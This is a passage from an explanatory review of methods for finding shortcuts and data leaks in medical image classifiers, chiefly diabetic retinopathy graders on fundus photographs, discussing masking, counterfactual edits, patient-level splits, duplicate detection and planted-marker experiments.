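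A high AUC with the relevant region covered is good evidence of a leak, but a low AUC is harder to interpret. The network trained on full X-rays fell to 0.47 when tested on the lungs alone, cut out along their outline, but reached 0.91 when the images included the whole rectangle around the lungs. Sourget and colleagues suggest that the area around the lungs may have supplied the missing evidence. Or the network may have performed badly because it had never been trained on images of lungs on a black background.

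A grey patch on a fundus photograph raises the same problem, because its straight edges and uniform colour are unlike anything in a retina. The network might respond as if the patch were a large haemorrhage, or lose confidence in every grade. Filling the area with texture from the surrounding retina is less disruptive. Another option is to train the network on randomly masked photographs, as Jethani and colleagues did with their second network.

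A network can also infer the diagnosis from the shape of the mask. Sourget and colleagues tested this by enlarging the masks only for the glaucoma photographs. For the network given only the disc, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. The network was evidently responding to the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Its original AUC of 0.78 may therefore partly reflect disc size.

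Masks cut to fit lesions would be even worse for testing DR classifiers, because a network could grade the eyes by counting patches. A photograph with thirty haemorrhages would have thirty patches, while a healthy one would have none. Covering the same area in every photograph avoids this. DR lesions can appear almost anywhere on the retina, so the most useful mask would probably cover the whole retina and leave only the border. A network that could still predict the grade from the border would be using a leak.

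Sourget and colleagues also made attribution maps with SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to the prediction by covering different combinations of regions. The map for a glaucoma photograph highlighted the disc, as expected for glaucoma, but couldn't show whether the network was using the disc's size or its diagnostic features. It also highlighted the edge of the eye, where the dataset's three cameras leave different marks. The AUC of 0.44 when the rectangle around the disc was covered suggests that these marks alone don't reveal the diagnosis.

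### Searching for the smallest deletion

A program can also choose which pixels to remove. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced a method called FGVis that looks for the smallest deletion that changes a network's answer. It combines the photograph x with a reference image r:

e = m × x + (1 − m) × r

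The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each colour of each pixel, where 1 keeps the original and 0 replaces it with the reference. The reference is the average colour of the training images, which is grey for everyday photographs. The network's input scale sets this colour to zero, so the edited image is simply m × x. The program starts with m = 1 everywhere and adjusts the mask to minimise

p(m × x) − λ Σ m_i

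where p is the probability of the chosen class. The second term rewards keeping pixels. If λ is 0.001, removing one value completely is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.001. A "preservation" version does the reverse and looks for the smallest part of the image that is enough to keep the prediction.

Searches like this can find adversarial patterns, which are small changes that alter a network's output without resembling any real feature. A mask could lower the grade 4 probability by leaving a faint speckle that disrupts the network, and the researcher would mistake the speckle for evidence. FGVis guards against this by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on the original photograph. A unit that originally had an activation of 3 may fall anywhere from 0 to 3 on the edited image, and one that had an activation of 0 should stay there. When an edit pushes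 a unit outside its range, the program blocks the gradient through that unit, so the gradient no longer favours pushing it further.

Wagner and colleagues tested the guard on 1,000 everyday photographs by trying to produce evidence for a class that was not in the picture. Without the guard, they succeeded every time in all four networks they tried, but with it they succeeded twice in one network and never in the others.

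The guard still lets the program find leaks that are visible in the original photograph, since a notch or dust spot there already activates the units that detect it. But it hides any leak that depends on something being absent. If a network has learned that photographs without a notch usually show diseased eyes, adding a notch would lower the score, and the guard prevents the program from finding this.

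A network can favour some classes even when given a plain grey reference image. Wagner and colleagues measured the entropy of each network's probabilities for this image, which would be 6.91 if all 1,000 classes were equally likely. AlexNet's entropy was 6.90, but GoogleNet's was only 4.08, the same as if its probability were spread evenly over about 59 classes. Anyone using a grey patch on a DR classifier can check for this by giving the network a completely grey image and looking at its grades.

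For the retinal test, they trained a network to detect referable DR on 80% of the EyePACS photographs and applied FGVis to the 89 photographs of DiaretDB1. The search stopped once the probability of referable DR fell below 10%. They then measured the percentage of photographs with each lesion type in which the deletion found that type, and compared it with an earlier study that used class activation maps:

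| Lesion type | FGVis, 25% overlap required | FGVis, 50% overlap required | Class activation maps, 50% overlap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 100 | 90.5 | 97.2 |
| Hard exudates | 94.7 | 81.6 | 93.3 |
| Soft exudates | 90.0 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Small red dots | 88.4 | 86.0 | 50 |

Wagner and colleagues justify the 25% rule by noting that their masks are fine and the experts' outlines are coarse. Under the stricter rule, FGVis did worse than the older maps on the three larger lesion types and much better on small red dots. Since removing the selected pixels lowers the score, this is more direct evidence that the network uses such dots than an attribution map gives. But the table doesn't show how much of the deletion fell outside the lesions. The masks also included parts of the vessels and the optic disc. The researchers think these could be signs of disease that the experts didn't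 mark, but they could also be shortcuts.

Their clearest example of bias comes from everyday photographs. Preservation masks for school buses kept the yellow paint, while those for minivans kept mostly edges, so the researchers swapped the colour channels. Among images that had been classified correctly, only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label after the swap, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. For a suspected colour cast in fundus photographs, a gentler edit would be better, such as shifting one camera's colours towards another's, because swapping channels would produce retinal colours that no camera records. The researchers also noticed that their masks for one network, VGG16, often highlighted the edge of the image, so a highlighted border on a fundus photograph could come from the network's design and still needs a test.

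### The same eye photographed twice

Clinics sometimes produce a natural version of this experiment when they photograph an eye twice. *Heatmap analysis for artificial intelligence explainability in diabetic retinopathy detection* (Malerbi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of Brazilian patients taken with a portable camera before and after drops had widened the pupil. The disease is the same in both photographs, but the focus, sharpness and lighting can differ. A retina specialist selected 210 pairs from 351 of adequate quality, choosing those with the same framing and no shadows or artefacts that would hinder comparison.

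The network gave each photograph a score from 0 (no DR) to 1 (DR). In 190 of the 210 pairs, the two scores differed by no more than 0.1, so dilation usually had little effect. Among the other 20 pairs, one eye with microaneurysms, exudates and haemorrhages scored 0.85 before dilation and 0 afterwards.

The final output, DR or no DR, changed in only 10 pairs. Seven of these were among the 20 pairs with large differences in score, and the other three had differences of 0.08 or less. One eye's output changed when its score went from 0 to 0.43, so the cut-off cannot be higher than 0.43. Another eye's score changed by 0.92 without changing the output, so its lower score, which was at most 0.08, must also have been above the cut-off. With such a low cut-off, most changes in the score do not change the output, so anyone testing an edit should record the score itself.

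Malerbi and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps within each pair. The total activation and the number of highlighted areas differed more in pairs with discordant scores, and they concluded that heatmaps help explain the network's decisions. This conclusion seems too strong, because Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the same activations and gradients that determine the score, so we would expect the heatmap and the score to change together whatever the cause.

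Their visual check is more relevant to leaks. In 15 of the 40 photographs from pairs with large score differences, some highlighted areas did not correspond to a lesion. The specialist also noticed slight differences in focus and sharpness within all the discordant pairs. Sharpness could be the cause of the score differences, but the specialist didn't check the concordant pairs for it, and they may contain similar differences. Blurring the sharper photograph of each pair until it matched the other would test this. The selection also excluded pairs in which shadows and artefacts might have had the largest effects. Several authors work for the company that makes the camera or have received payments from it.

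### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a real photograph edited just enough to change the classifier's prediction. The edit can add information, for example by drawing haemorrhages on a healthy retina, whereas covering a region only removes it.

The version in Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, is activation maximisation that starts from a real photograph instead of noise. The program looks for the image x that maximises

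log p_k(x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε

where p_k is the probability of the chosen class, x₀ is the original photograph and ε is the largest distance allowed. The distance limit does the work of the penalty in ordinary activation maximisation, by keeping the result recognisable as the same eye.

The choice of p in the distance determines which kinds of change are penalised least. With the ordinary distance, p = 2, changing one value by 1 and changing 100 values by 0.1 each both give a distance of 1. With p = 1.5, the single change still gives 1 but the spread-out change gives about 2.2, so the program tends to make a few strong edits. With p = 4, the spread-out change gives only 0.32. A dust spot would therefore show up more easily with a low p and a colour cast with a high one, so a search for leaks should try both.

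Counterfactual images made using an ordinary network are poor because the program can change the network's prediction with invisible adversarial patterns. Robust training reduces this problem. For each training photograph, it searches for the small alteration that changes the network's probabilities the most, then adjusts the weights so that this alteration has less effect on the probabilities. The network becomes much less sensitive to small alterations, so the program has to make visible changes to the image to alter the prediction.

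Robust training also made the network much less accurate. Boreiko and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities of a plain and a robust network. They compared all three on EyePACS and on Messidor, an external French dataset, after leaving out mild cases:

| Network | Accuracy, EyePACS | Accuracy after an adversarial attack, EyePACS | Accuracy, Messidor | Overlap of counterfactual changes with lesions (IoU), IDRiD |
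|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.5% | 15.2% | 89.5% | 0.07 |
| Robust | 78.4% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 0.13 |
| Average of both | 89.7% | 19.4% | 87.9% | 0.13 |

The combined network is as accurate as the plain network on EyePACS, and its counterfactual changes overlap with lesions as much as the robust network's do. This suggests that the robust network largely determines the visible changes. If the clinic uses the combined network, the counterfactual images explain the classifier in use. But someone who audits an existing plain network by combining it with a robust one could miss a leak that only the plain network uses.

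When the program changed an image of a diseased eye into one of a healthy eye, it smoothed out the main lesions. In one example it left a bright artefact near the optic nerve unchanged. Removing the lesions may have been enough to reach the target without touching the artefact, so the example doesn't establish Boreiko and colleagues' conclusion that the network had correctly learned to ignore it.

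The program also changed only pixels inside the eye, so it could not reveal a leak in the black surround. The researchers had cropped the photographs tightly and removed poor ones before training. Their results are therefore better evidence that the network uses lesions than that it has no leaks.

### Using a generator to make realistic edits

Some of these images look unnatural. The program often covered lesions with invented blood vessels, for example. To make the edits more realistic, the same group used a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, add noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of the process and then remove it again. At each step, they shift the generator's result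 in the direction

λ_c × g_class − λ_d × g_distance

Here g_class is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, g_distance is the direction that takes the image further from the original, and the two λ values set their strengths. The group also found a way to explain a plain network with help from a robust one. They adjust the robust network's gradient to lie within 30 degrees of the plain network's, so the edit still roughly follows the plain network.

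*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) found that ophthalmologists and AI researchers could not distinguish the generated fundus photographs from real ones. However, a realistic picture may not accurately show what the classifier uses.

The generator may leave out the leak. Boreiko and colleagues had warned that what a generator has learned about normal images could hide undesired behaviour by the classifier. The later diffusion model learned mostly from EyePACS photographs of good or excellent quality, so it may be unable to draw the glare or blur that a classifier trained on all the photographs had learned to use. Even the invented vessels in the earlier pictures may have been informative, since they showed a change that shifted the network's prediction towards a healthier eye.

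The generator can also add details of its own, as with synthetic images. Because EyePACS had few severe cases, Ilanchezian and colleagues added two other datasets to the generator's training data, but not to the classifiers'. By their counts, these datasets supplied 1,521 of the 2,001 images with severe or proliferative disease (76%). If those images differ from the EyePACS images in colour or sharpness, the generator could add that look whenever it draws severe lesions. The researchers suspect that generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, mix patient characteristics with camera type and lighting.

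A useful control is to add noise to the photograph and then remove it without classifier guidance. Any remaining change comes from the generator. If the full counterfactual still contains a suspicious feature, the researcher can add only that feature to the original photograph by hand and see whether the classifier's score changes.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A counterfactual that changes lesions, colour and sharpness together doesn't show which change mattered. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) address this in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* with StylEx, a GAN that they train using information from the classifier. The generator has to reproduce each photograph closely enough that the classifier gives the copy a similar output. This pushes the generator to represent the features the classifier uses, even subtle ones.

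The generator represents each image as a long list of numbers, many of which control a single visible attribute. The program raises and lowers one number at a time and records the change in the classifier's prediction. It ranks the attributes by how often they change the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then looks at the pairs of images and suggests what each attribute is and why it might predict the label.

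The classifiers for fundus photographs predicted smoking, high blood pressure and sex; none of the tasks was DR grading. Wider veins raised the prediction of smoking, and narrower arteries raised the prediction of high blood pressure. Both match known medical associations. More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the prediction that a patient was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel thought that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in the dataset might explain the result.

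The clearest signs of confounding came from other kinds of image. In photographs of the front of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the prediction of low haemoglobin, probably because low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected the prediction of an abnormality, and the panel suspected this was because hospitals often X-ray sicker patients with portable machines. Because exposure affects the whole image, its role is obvious in a pair of images that differ only in exposure, but not in a heatmap.

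StylEx can still miss leaks. It discards attributes that raise the prediction in some images and lower it in others, so it could discard a camera trace whose effect depends on the grade. Lang and colleagues also found attributes that the experts could not interpret. They present the method as a source of hypotheses, because changing one of the generator's numbers may alter the image in ways that people don't notice.

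In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues introduced FastDiME, a method for removing a suspected shortcut from an image or adding it, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. They use a classifier that recognises the shortcut to guide a diffusion model, which makes the change. An automatically generated mask keeps the rest of the image close to the original. They then compare the disease classifier's predictions on the two versions.

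This suits leak detection better than editing the image to show a healthier or sicker eye, because the disease classifier doesn't influence the edit. The researchers tested it on chest X-rays, skin photographs and pictures of faces, but not on fundus photographs. A DR version would need examples with and without the suspected feature to train the first classifier. It would also be important to check that removing a lens mark doesn't remove similar-looking microaneurysms.

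### Combining the methods: COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The fullest example of these methods being used together also comes from outside ophthalmology. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive X-rays in the training data came from one source and the negative ones from another, which is the most extreme form of the problem with clinics A and B.

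The networks were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but their AUC fell below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. This drop revealed a problem but did not identify its cause. Attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the X-rays and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a GAN to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the GAN altered the same kinds of markings.

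The GAN learned from the two sets of X-rays, so its changes show how the sources differ, including in ways the classifier may ignore. The maps came from the classifier but could not show what it was using in each region. Agreement between the two gave much stronger reason to suspect the markings. The researchers then swapped markings between X-rays, which changed the networks' scores.

They also warn that a shortcut may not reduce performance at a new hospital. If that hospital also uses a marker mainly for its sickest patients, a network that relies on the marker will pass the external test, and only editing the marker would reveal the problem.

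## Finding leaks by checking datasets and test results

An external test revealed the problem with the COVID-19 networks before anyone had made an attribution map. Researchers can find many other leaks by checking patient numbers, file properties and test scores, without examining how the network uses pixels.

### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

To split a dataset by patient, a researcher randomly assigns patients, rather than individual photographs, to the training, validation and test sets. All of a patient's photographs, including those from later visits, go into the same set. Because severe disease is rare, it helps to group patients by the grade of their worse eye first, then split each group in the same proportions.

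*BRSET* (Nakayama, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Brazilian dataset of 16,266 photographs from 8,524 patients and reports an AUC of 0.97 for a ConvNeXt V2 network trained to detect DR. Jespersen (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Learning for Clinical Decision-Making*, alleges that this study suffered from data leakage. Jespersen's reproduction with the same type of network reached 0.93 when patients were kept separate.

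Nakayama and colleagues put 70% of the photographs in the training set, set aside a fifth of those for validation and tested on the remaining 30%. They matched the mix of labels across the sets, but they do not mention keeping each patient's photographs in the same set. If they split the photographs at random and no patient had more than two, about 53% of the test photographs would have had another photograph of the same patient among those used to fit the weights.

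They do state that BRSET contains no duplicate images, and they published their code. But images of a patient's two eyes are not duplicates, so one could be in the training set and the other in the test set. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, a study of bone X-rays, likewise acknowledges that removing duplicate files from its own data does not show that the training and test patients are different people.

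The allegation is plausible, but the fall from 0.97 to 0.93 doesn't measure the effect of leakage precisely. The first figure is one team's published result and the second is another team's reproduction, so differences in training or in the choice of test patients could account for part of the fall. A fairer comparison would be to train the same network with the same settings several times, splitting the data by photograph in half the runs and by patient in the other half.

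Researchers can also check for leaks without retraining the network. They can divide the test photographs by whether the patient's other eye is in the training set, then compare the AUC of the two groups. The label file for BRSET includes a patient number for every photograph, according to PhysioNet, which hosts the dataset. The patient's sex would be a particularly sensitive label for this test, because it is always the same for both eyes. A network that had memorised patients should predict sex much better when it has trained on the other eye.

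Contamination also distorts comparisons between studies. *Deep Learning for Comprehensive Analysis of Retinal Fundus Images* compares its own AUC of 0.98 on BRSET with an earlier study's 0.97. If one study split its data by patient and the other by photograph, the difference of 0.01 would be weak evidence that the newer network is better. The number of photographs in each set doesn't show how the data were split, so a paper should also give the number of patients in each set and confirm that no patient appears in more than one.

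### Finding copies across datasets

Patient numbers can't show whether two datasets share patients if the datasets use different numbering. This matters because researchers often combine public datasets. *kaggle blindness (2019)*, which finished 76th of 2,943 in the APTOS competition, trained all its networks on the 2015 EyePACS photographs before adapting them to APTOS. The networks did much worse without this step. Anyone testing such a network on a third dataset would need to know where that dataset's photographs came from.

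Retinal-Lesions, for example, includes photographs from both the training and test sets of EyePACS, although it looks like a separate dataset. A network trained on EyePACS may already have trained on some of them. Biswas and colleagues divided the photographs they used into subsets A and B according to which EyePACS set they came from. Their EyePACS-trained network correctly graded 78% of the severe cases in A and 54% in B. For proliferative cases, it correctly graded 64% in A and 32% in B.

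Memorisation could explain these gaps if A came from the training set, as the order in which the subsets are described suggests. But the network graded 57% of the moderate cases correctly in both subsets, so memorisation cannot have helped equally at every grade. The severe and proliferative groups are also small, with 45 to 136 photographs each, and one subset may contain clearer cases.

A program can find exact copies by computing a short code from each file's bytes and looking for matching codes. This would miss the copies in Retinal-Lesions, because its creators cropped the photographs and resized them to 896 by 896 pixels. Finding these requires a near-duplicate search, which compares the pictures instead of the files.

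One simple way to find duplicate photographs is to shrink each one to a grey image 9 pixels wide and 8 high, then record whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right. This gives eight yes-or-no answers per row, or 64 in all. Two copies of a photograph should differ in only a few answers, even if one is smaller or more heavily compressed. The program should crop each photograph to the edge of the retina before shrinking it, and should also try mirrored and upside-down versions.

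Fundus photographs are difficult for this method because they all show a bright disc on a black background. Comparing the 88,702 EyePACS photographs with the 3,662 APTOS training photographs means checking about 325 million pairs, so one false match per million pairs would leave about 325 to inspect. Then comparing how the blood vessels branch, which differs from eye to eye, would remove most of these false matches. It could also find photographs of the same eye from different visits, which comparing the 64 answers might miss.

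### Predicting the grade without the retina

A researcher can look for an acquisition leak by trying to predict the grade without using the image of the retina. They make a table with one row per photograph, listing its width, height, aspect ratio, file format, file size, compression setting and, if known, camera. They then train a small model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict the grade from these columns, and test it on other patients. Repeating the process with the grades shuffled among patients shows how high an AUC can arise by chance.

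Researchers in other fields already use this check. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* tried to predict heart attacks from the ECG machine's brand, software version, location and cart number.

File format alone can help predict DR in merged retinal datasets. *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals* used Messidor-2, whose photographs are PNG files from a Topcon camera, and BRSET, whose photographs are JPEG files from Nikon and Canon cameras. About 42% of the graded Messidor-2 photographs show some DR, compared with 6.4% of those in BRSET. If someone merged the two datasets in full, labelling every PNG file as diseased would give an AUC of 0.67.

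The study kept only BRSET photographs from people with diabetes, to make the datasets more comparable. Based on Nakayama and colleagues' counts, about 25% of those photographs show DR. With that percentage, the same rule would have an AUC of 0.59, so choosing comparable patients weakens the leak but does not remove it.

A cross-table of image size and grade would also confirm or refute the claim that image dimensions predict the grade in APTOS 2019. Documented measurements of this link are hard to find, but anyone with the training files could measure it in minutes.

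Width and height depend on the camera and the software, but file size also depends on the picture. Sharp photographs with many small lesions compress less well than smooth ones, so file size could predict the grade partly because of the disease. A model that uses only width, height and format avoids this problem.

File properties do not include marks in the picture itself, such as a notch. To check for these marks, the researcher can train a small network on photographs with the whole retina covered, as described earlier.

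None of these models shows that the DR classifier uses the leak. Resizing may have removed the trace, or lesions may have been more useful for predicting DR. A simple next step is to calculate the classifier's AUC separately for each camera. The clinic rule described earlier had an AUC of 0.75 overall but 0.5 within each clinic. If a real classifier's AUC is almost as high within each camera as it is overall, differences between cameras contribute little to it. This check is possible with BRSET, which records the camera for every photograph, with about 65% from the Canon and 35% from the Nikon.

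A study of knee X-rays shows how easily networks find such traces. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* reports that researchers trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and that the networks were surprisingly accurate. Knees contain no plausible sign of either habit. The researchers point to differences in equipment and clinical site as an explanation, and they found that a network could even learn the year of an X-ray. When they prevented a network from learning one of these cues, it learned another, so removing a known leak doesn't guarantee that the network will use signs of the disease instead.

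DR researchers can use the same approach as a control by training their usual network to predict something that the retina should not reveal, such as the weekday of the visit. If the network succeeds, the photographs contain traces of how the clinic worked, and the researchers can check whether those traces are also associated with the grade. In mBRSET, networks failed to predict insurance status, which is mildly reassuring about that dataset.

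### What a drop on outside photographs means

An external test uses photographs from clinics or cameras that supplied no training data. Biswas and colleagues tested their EyePACS-trained network on two such datasets, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 75% on Messidor-2 and to 50% on IDRiD. These drops alone don't establish that the network relied on shortcuts in EyePACS.

But the datasets have different mixes of grades. On EyePACS, the network correctly graded 97% of the photographs without DR, only 16% of the mild cases and between 51% and 64% of the cases at each higher grade. Photographs without DR make up 74% of the EyePACS test set, 58% of Messidor-2 and 33% of the IDRiD test set. Overall accuracy would therefore be lower on Messidor-2 and IDRiD even if the network did as well at each grade as it did on EyePACS.

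We can calculate that effect by applying the EyePACS success rates to the grades in the other datasets. For IDRiD, this gives about 69 correct answers out of 103, or 67%.

| Test set | Photographs | Accuracy | Accuracy expected from the grade mix | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 53,576 | 83% | 83% | 0.88 |
| Messidor-2 | 1,744 | 75% | 73% | 0.87 |
| IDRiD | 103 | 50% | 67% | 0.84 |

The grade mix accounts for the whole drop on Messidor-2, where the network did slightly better than expected. It accounts for about half of the drop on IDRiD. The remaining 17 points are probably not due to chance, since the margin of error for 103 photographs is about 10 points.

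On IDRiD, the network did worse than on EyePACS for eyes without DR and for moderate cases, but it correctly graded 16 of the 19 severe cases (84%), compared with 51% on EyePACS. This suggests that it tended to give IDRiD photographs higher grades. The AUC fell much less than the accuracy, which is consistent with this, because adding the same amount to every score can change the grades but not the order of the photographs, and AUC depends only on that order.

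Several things could raise the grades. Clinicians in India may have drawn the line between moderate and severe disease differently from those who graded EyePACS, in which case some of the network's errors are disagreements between graders. IDRiD's camera may also produce sharper or higher-contrast images, which make lesions more prominent. Biswas and colleagues list lighting, camera operators, patients' age and ethnicity, and how clinics store images as other possible reasons. A shortcut could have the same effect, for instance if IDRiD's colours resemble those of an EyePACS clinic with many severe cases. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* likewise treats shortcut learning as one of several reasons medical networks fail on new scanners or populations.

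Another of their results counts against a large loss of useful features. They trained a second network on IDRiD's own 413 training photographs. Its AUC on the IDRiD test set was 0.84, almost the same as the EyePACS-trained network's. This suggests that the IDRiD test photographs are difficult even for a network trained on photographs from the same clinic, though the small training set limits the comparison.

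A researcher could use some of the IDRiD photographs to adjust the network's thresholds, then test it again on the rest. If accuracy recovered, the network would still be ranking the eyes reasonably well. But it could also be using a shortcut, because new thresholds would correct for a camera trace that added the same amount to every score. To separate the causes, the researcher could have one group of specialists regrade samples from both datasets, then adjust the colours and sharpness of the IDRiD photographs to match EyePACS.

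Jespersen found a much larger drop. The ConvNeXt V2 network trained on BRSET had an AUC of 0.56 on outside photographs, little better than guessing. A different share of healthy eyes cannot explain the drop, because AUC does not depend on that share. A higher proportion of mild cases, however, would lower AUC.

The outside photographs presumably came from mBRSET, the only other dataset the thesis describes. The mBRSET photographs come from a handheld camera and most BRSET photographs from tabletop cameras, so differences in image quality probably contributed. But the mBRSET photographs contain enough information to detect the disease, since Fernandes and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.94 for referable DR by training on them.

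The patients also differ, since only about 16% of the BRSET photographs come from people with diabetes, while everyone in mBRSET has it. A network trained on BRSET could score well partly by recognising features, such as age, that distinguish people with diabetes from other eye patients. Those features would help little in mBRSET. Calculating the network's AUC on only the BRSET patients with diabetes would test this. If the AUC fell well below 0.93, the choice of patients would explain part of the external drop.

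### Information a network has but may not use

Researchers sometimes look for shortcuts by checking whether they can decode an attribute, such as age or camera, from a network's internal activations. They freeze the trained network, then train a simple model to predict the attribute from the activations in the network's last layer before the output. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, notes that earlier studies could often recover sensitive attributes this way.

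Being able to decode an attribute from a network does not show that the network uses it. Suppose the last layer contains two numbers, L for lesions and A for age, and the DR score is 3L + 0A. A second model can predict the patient's age perfectly from A, but changing A doesn't change the score. Age may also be decodable from L alone if older patients have more lesions, even though the network uses only lesions.

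Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed a more direct test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They vary how much information about an attribute the network encodes and check whether its errors across groups also change. In their main experiment, the network detected effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and the attribute was age.

The network has a second output that predicts age. During training, the gradient from this output is multiplied by a chosen factor before it helps adjust the layers that both outputs share. A positive factor makes these layers encode age more strongly, while a negative factor reverses the gradient, so training removes information about age. Training with 25 factors and five random starts for each produced 125 networks.

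They measured how well a simple model could decode age from each network. Guessing the average age gave an average error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The ordinary effusion network had an error of 11.9 years, so it encoded some information about age even though it wasn't trained to.

They also measured how the rates of true and false positives changed with age. They fitted a curve to each rate and averaged the sizes of the two slopes, calling the result separation, s. A value of 0 means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. Over Δa years, performance changes by a factor of roughly

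e^(s × Δa)

so a separation of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade.

If the network uses age as a shortcut, removing information about age should make its errors more even. Separation should therefore fall as the error in decoding age rises, giving a negative correlation. To check that the test works, Brown and colleagues made two further training sets by leaving out some of the X-rays. Patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without it in the biased set, and about the same age in the balanced set.

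| Training set | AUC for effusion | Correlation between age-decoding error and separation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test result was strongest where the researchers had strengthened the link with age, and not significant where they had removed it. The AUC was highest for the biased set, so someone choosing a network by AUC alone would have picked the one that relied most on age.

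They also compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with decoding errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Networks trained on the balanced set had an average separation of 0.0016, or a 1.6% difference in performance per decade, while those trained on the biased set had a separation of 0.0384, or 47% per decade. Decoding age alone would not have shown this difference.

Uneven errors do not prove a shortcut either. In a network for skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age did not significantly change this pattern (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that the labels or images may be of lower quality for some groups. But the correlation is not far from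 the −0.224 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, so the result is only weak evidence that the acne network does not use age.

A DR researcher could apply the test to the cameras in BRSET by varying how strongly a network encodes the camera and measuring whether the gap in sensitivity between Canon and Nikon photographs grows or shrinks. Each camera would need enough diseased eyes for a reliable estimate, and the factors would have to produce a wide range of encoding strengths. The test shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how much it matters. Because it requires training many new networks, it reveals what a training method and dataset tend to produce, so a hospital that has bought a finished classifier would still have to test that classifier by editing photographs.

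## Experiments with known shortcuts: how often the methods find them

If an attribution map shows nothing suspicious, the classifier may have no shortcut, or the map may have failed to show one. Researchers cannot tell which is true of an ordinary classifier, because nobody has a full list of what it learned. Experimenters therefore plant a shortcut by adding a cue, such as a printed tag, to the training images of one class and training a network on the result. They then add the cue to new images to check whether it changes the network's predictions. If it does, they know what a correct explanation should show and can measure how often a method shows it.

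Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that ordinary test scores can't replace that check if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Planted shortcuts can test whether a method helps an auditor confirm a suspected shortcut or discover one that nobody suspected. Most methods do better at confirming. An auditor who suspects that a classifier uses the notch in EyePACS images can choose photographs with notches, make attribution maps for the grade that the notch seems to predict, and look at the border. An auditor without that suspicion has to notice the notch among vessels, lesions and noise, and may have no photographs that contain it.

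### Markers planted in retinal images

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, planted markers in fundus photographs and confirmed that networks relied on them. In the training photographs, the marker correlated with moderate or worse DR. In one experiment it was in a black corner outside the retina, and in another it was at a fixed place inside the retina. The researchers then graded photographs from APTOS and DDR, another public dataset, neither of which had supplied training data. They graded each set without the marker, with the marker following the same pattern as in training, and with that pattern reversed. These are the quadratic weighted kappas for an ordinary network, averaged over three training runs:

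| Marker | Test set | No marker | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a corner | APTOS | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.604 |
| In a corner | DDR | 0.680 | 0.802 | 0.644 |
| Inside the retina | APTOS | 0.835 | 0.818 | 0.639 |
| Inside the retina | DDR | 0.681 | 0.800 | 0.633 |

Reversing the pattern lowered kappa by 0.16 to 0.19. Adding the marker to a photograph changed the grade the network gave it about a quarter of the time. On DDR, the marker raised kappa from 0.68 to 0.80 when it followed the training pattern, so testing only on such photographs would have made the network look much better than it was. Networks trained with DECO, a method designed to help them cope with unfamiliar datasets, relied on the marker even more, and reversing the pattern lowered their kappa by 0.21 to 0.23.

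The researchers' own network still relied on the marker when it was inside the retina, although the network's design should make shortcuts easier to see. The network compares each part of a photograph with 14 learned patterns meant to represent lesions and calculates the grade only from how strongly each pattern is present, so anyone can trace the score to particular patterns and places. Reversing the training link between marker and grade lowered kappa by 0.26 on APTOS and 0.20 on DDR, and adding the marker changed the grade in about half the photographs. A display of "lesion" patterns can evidently include something that is not a lesion, even when it shows exactly what the network used.

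The corner marker had almost no effect on this network, but only because of the mask the program uses to separate the retina from the black surround. The standard mask keeps only the largest connected bright area, which excludes the marker, and the marker changed the grade in just 0.3% of photographs in both APTOS and DDR. A simpler mask counts every sufficiently bright pixel as retina, including a white marker in the corner. With that mask, the marker changed the grade in 59% of APTOS photographs and 77% of DDR photographs. Zhang and colleagues used the same weights and photographs with both masks, so the mask had to be the cause of the difference. An attribution map might have highlighted the corner, but it would not have shown that the mask let the marker affect the grade.

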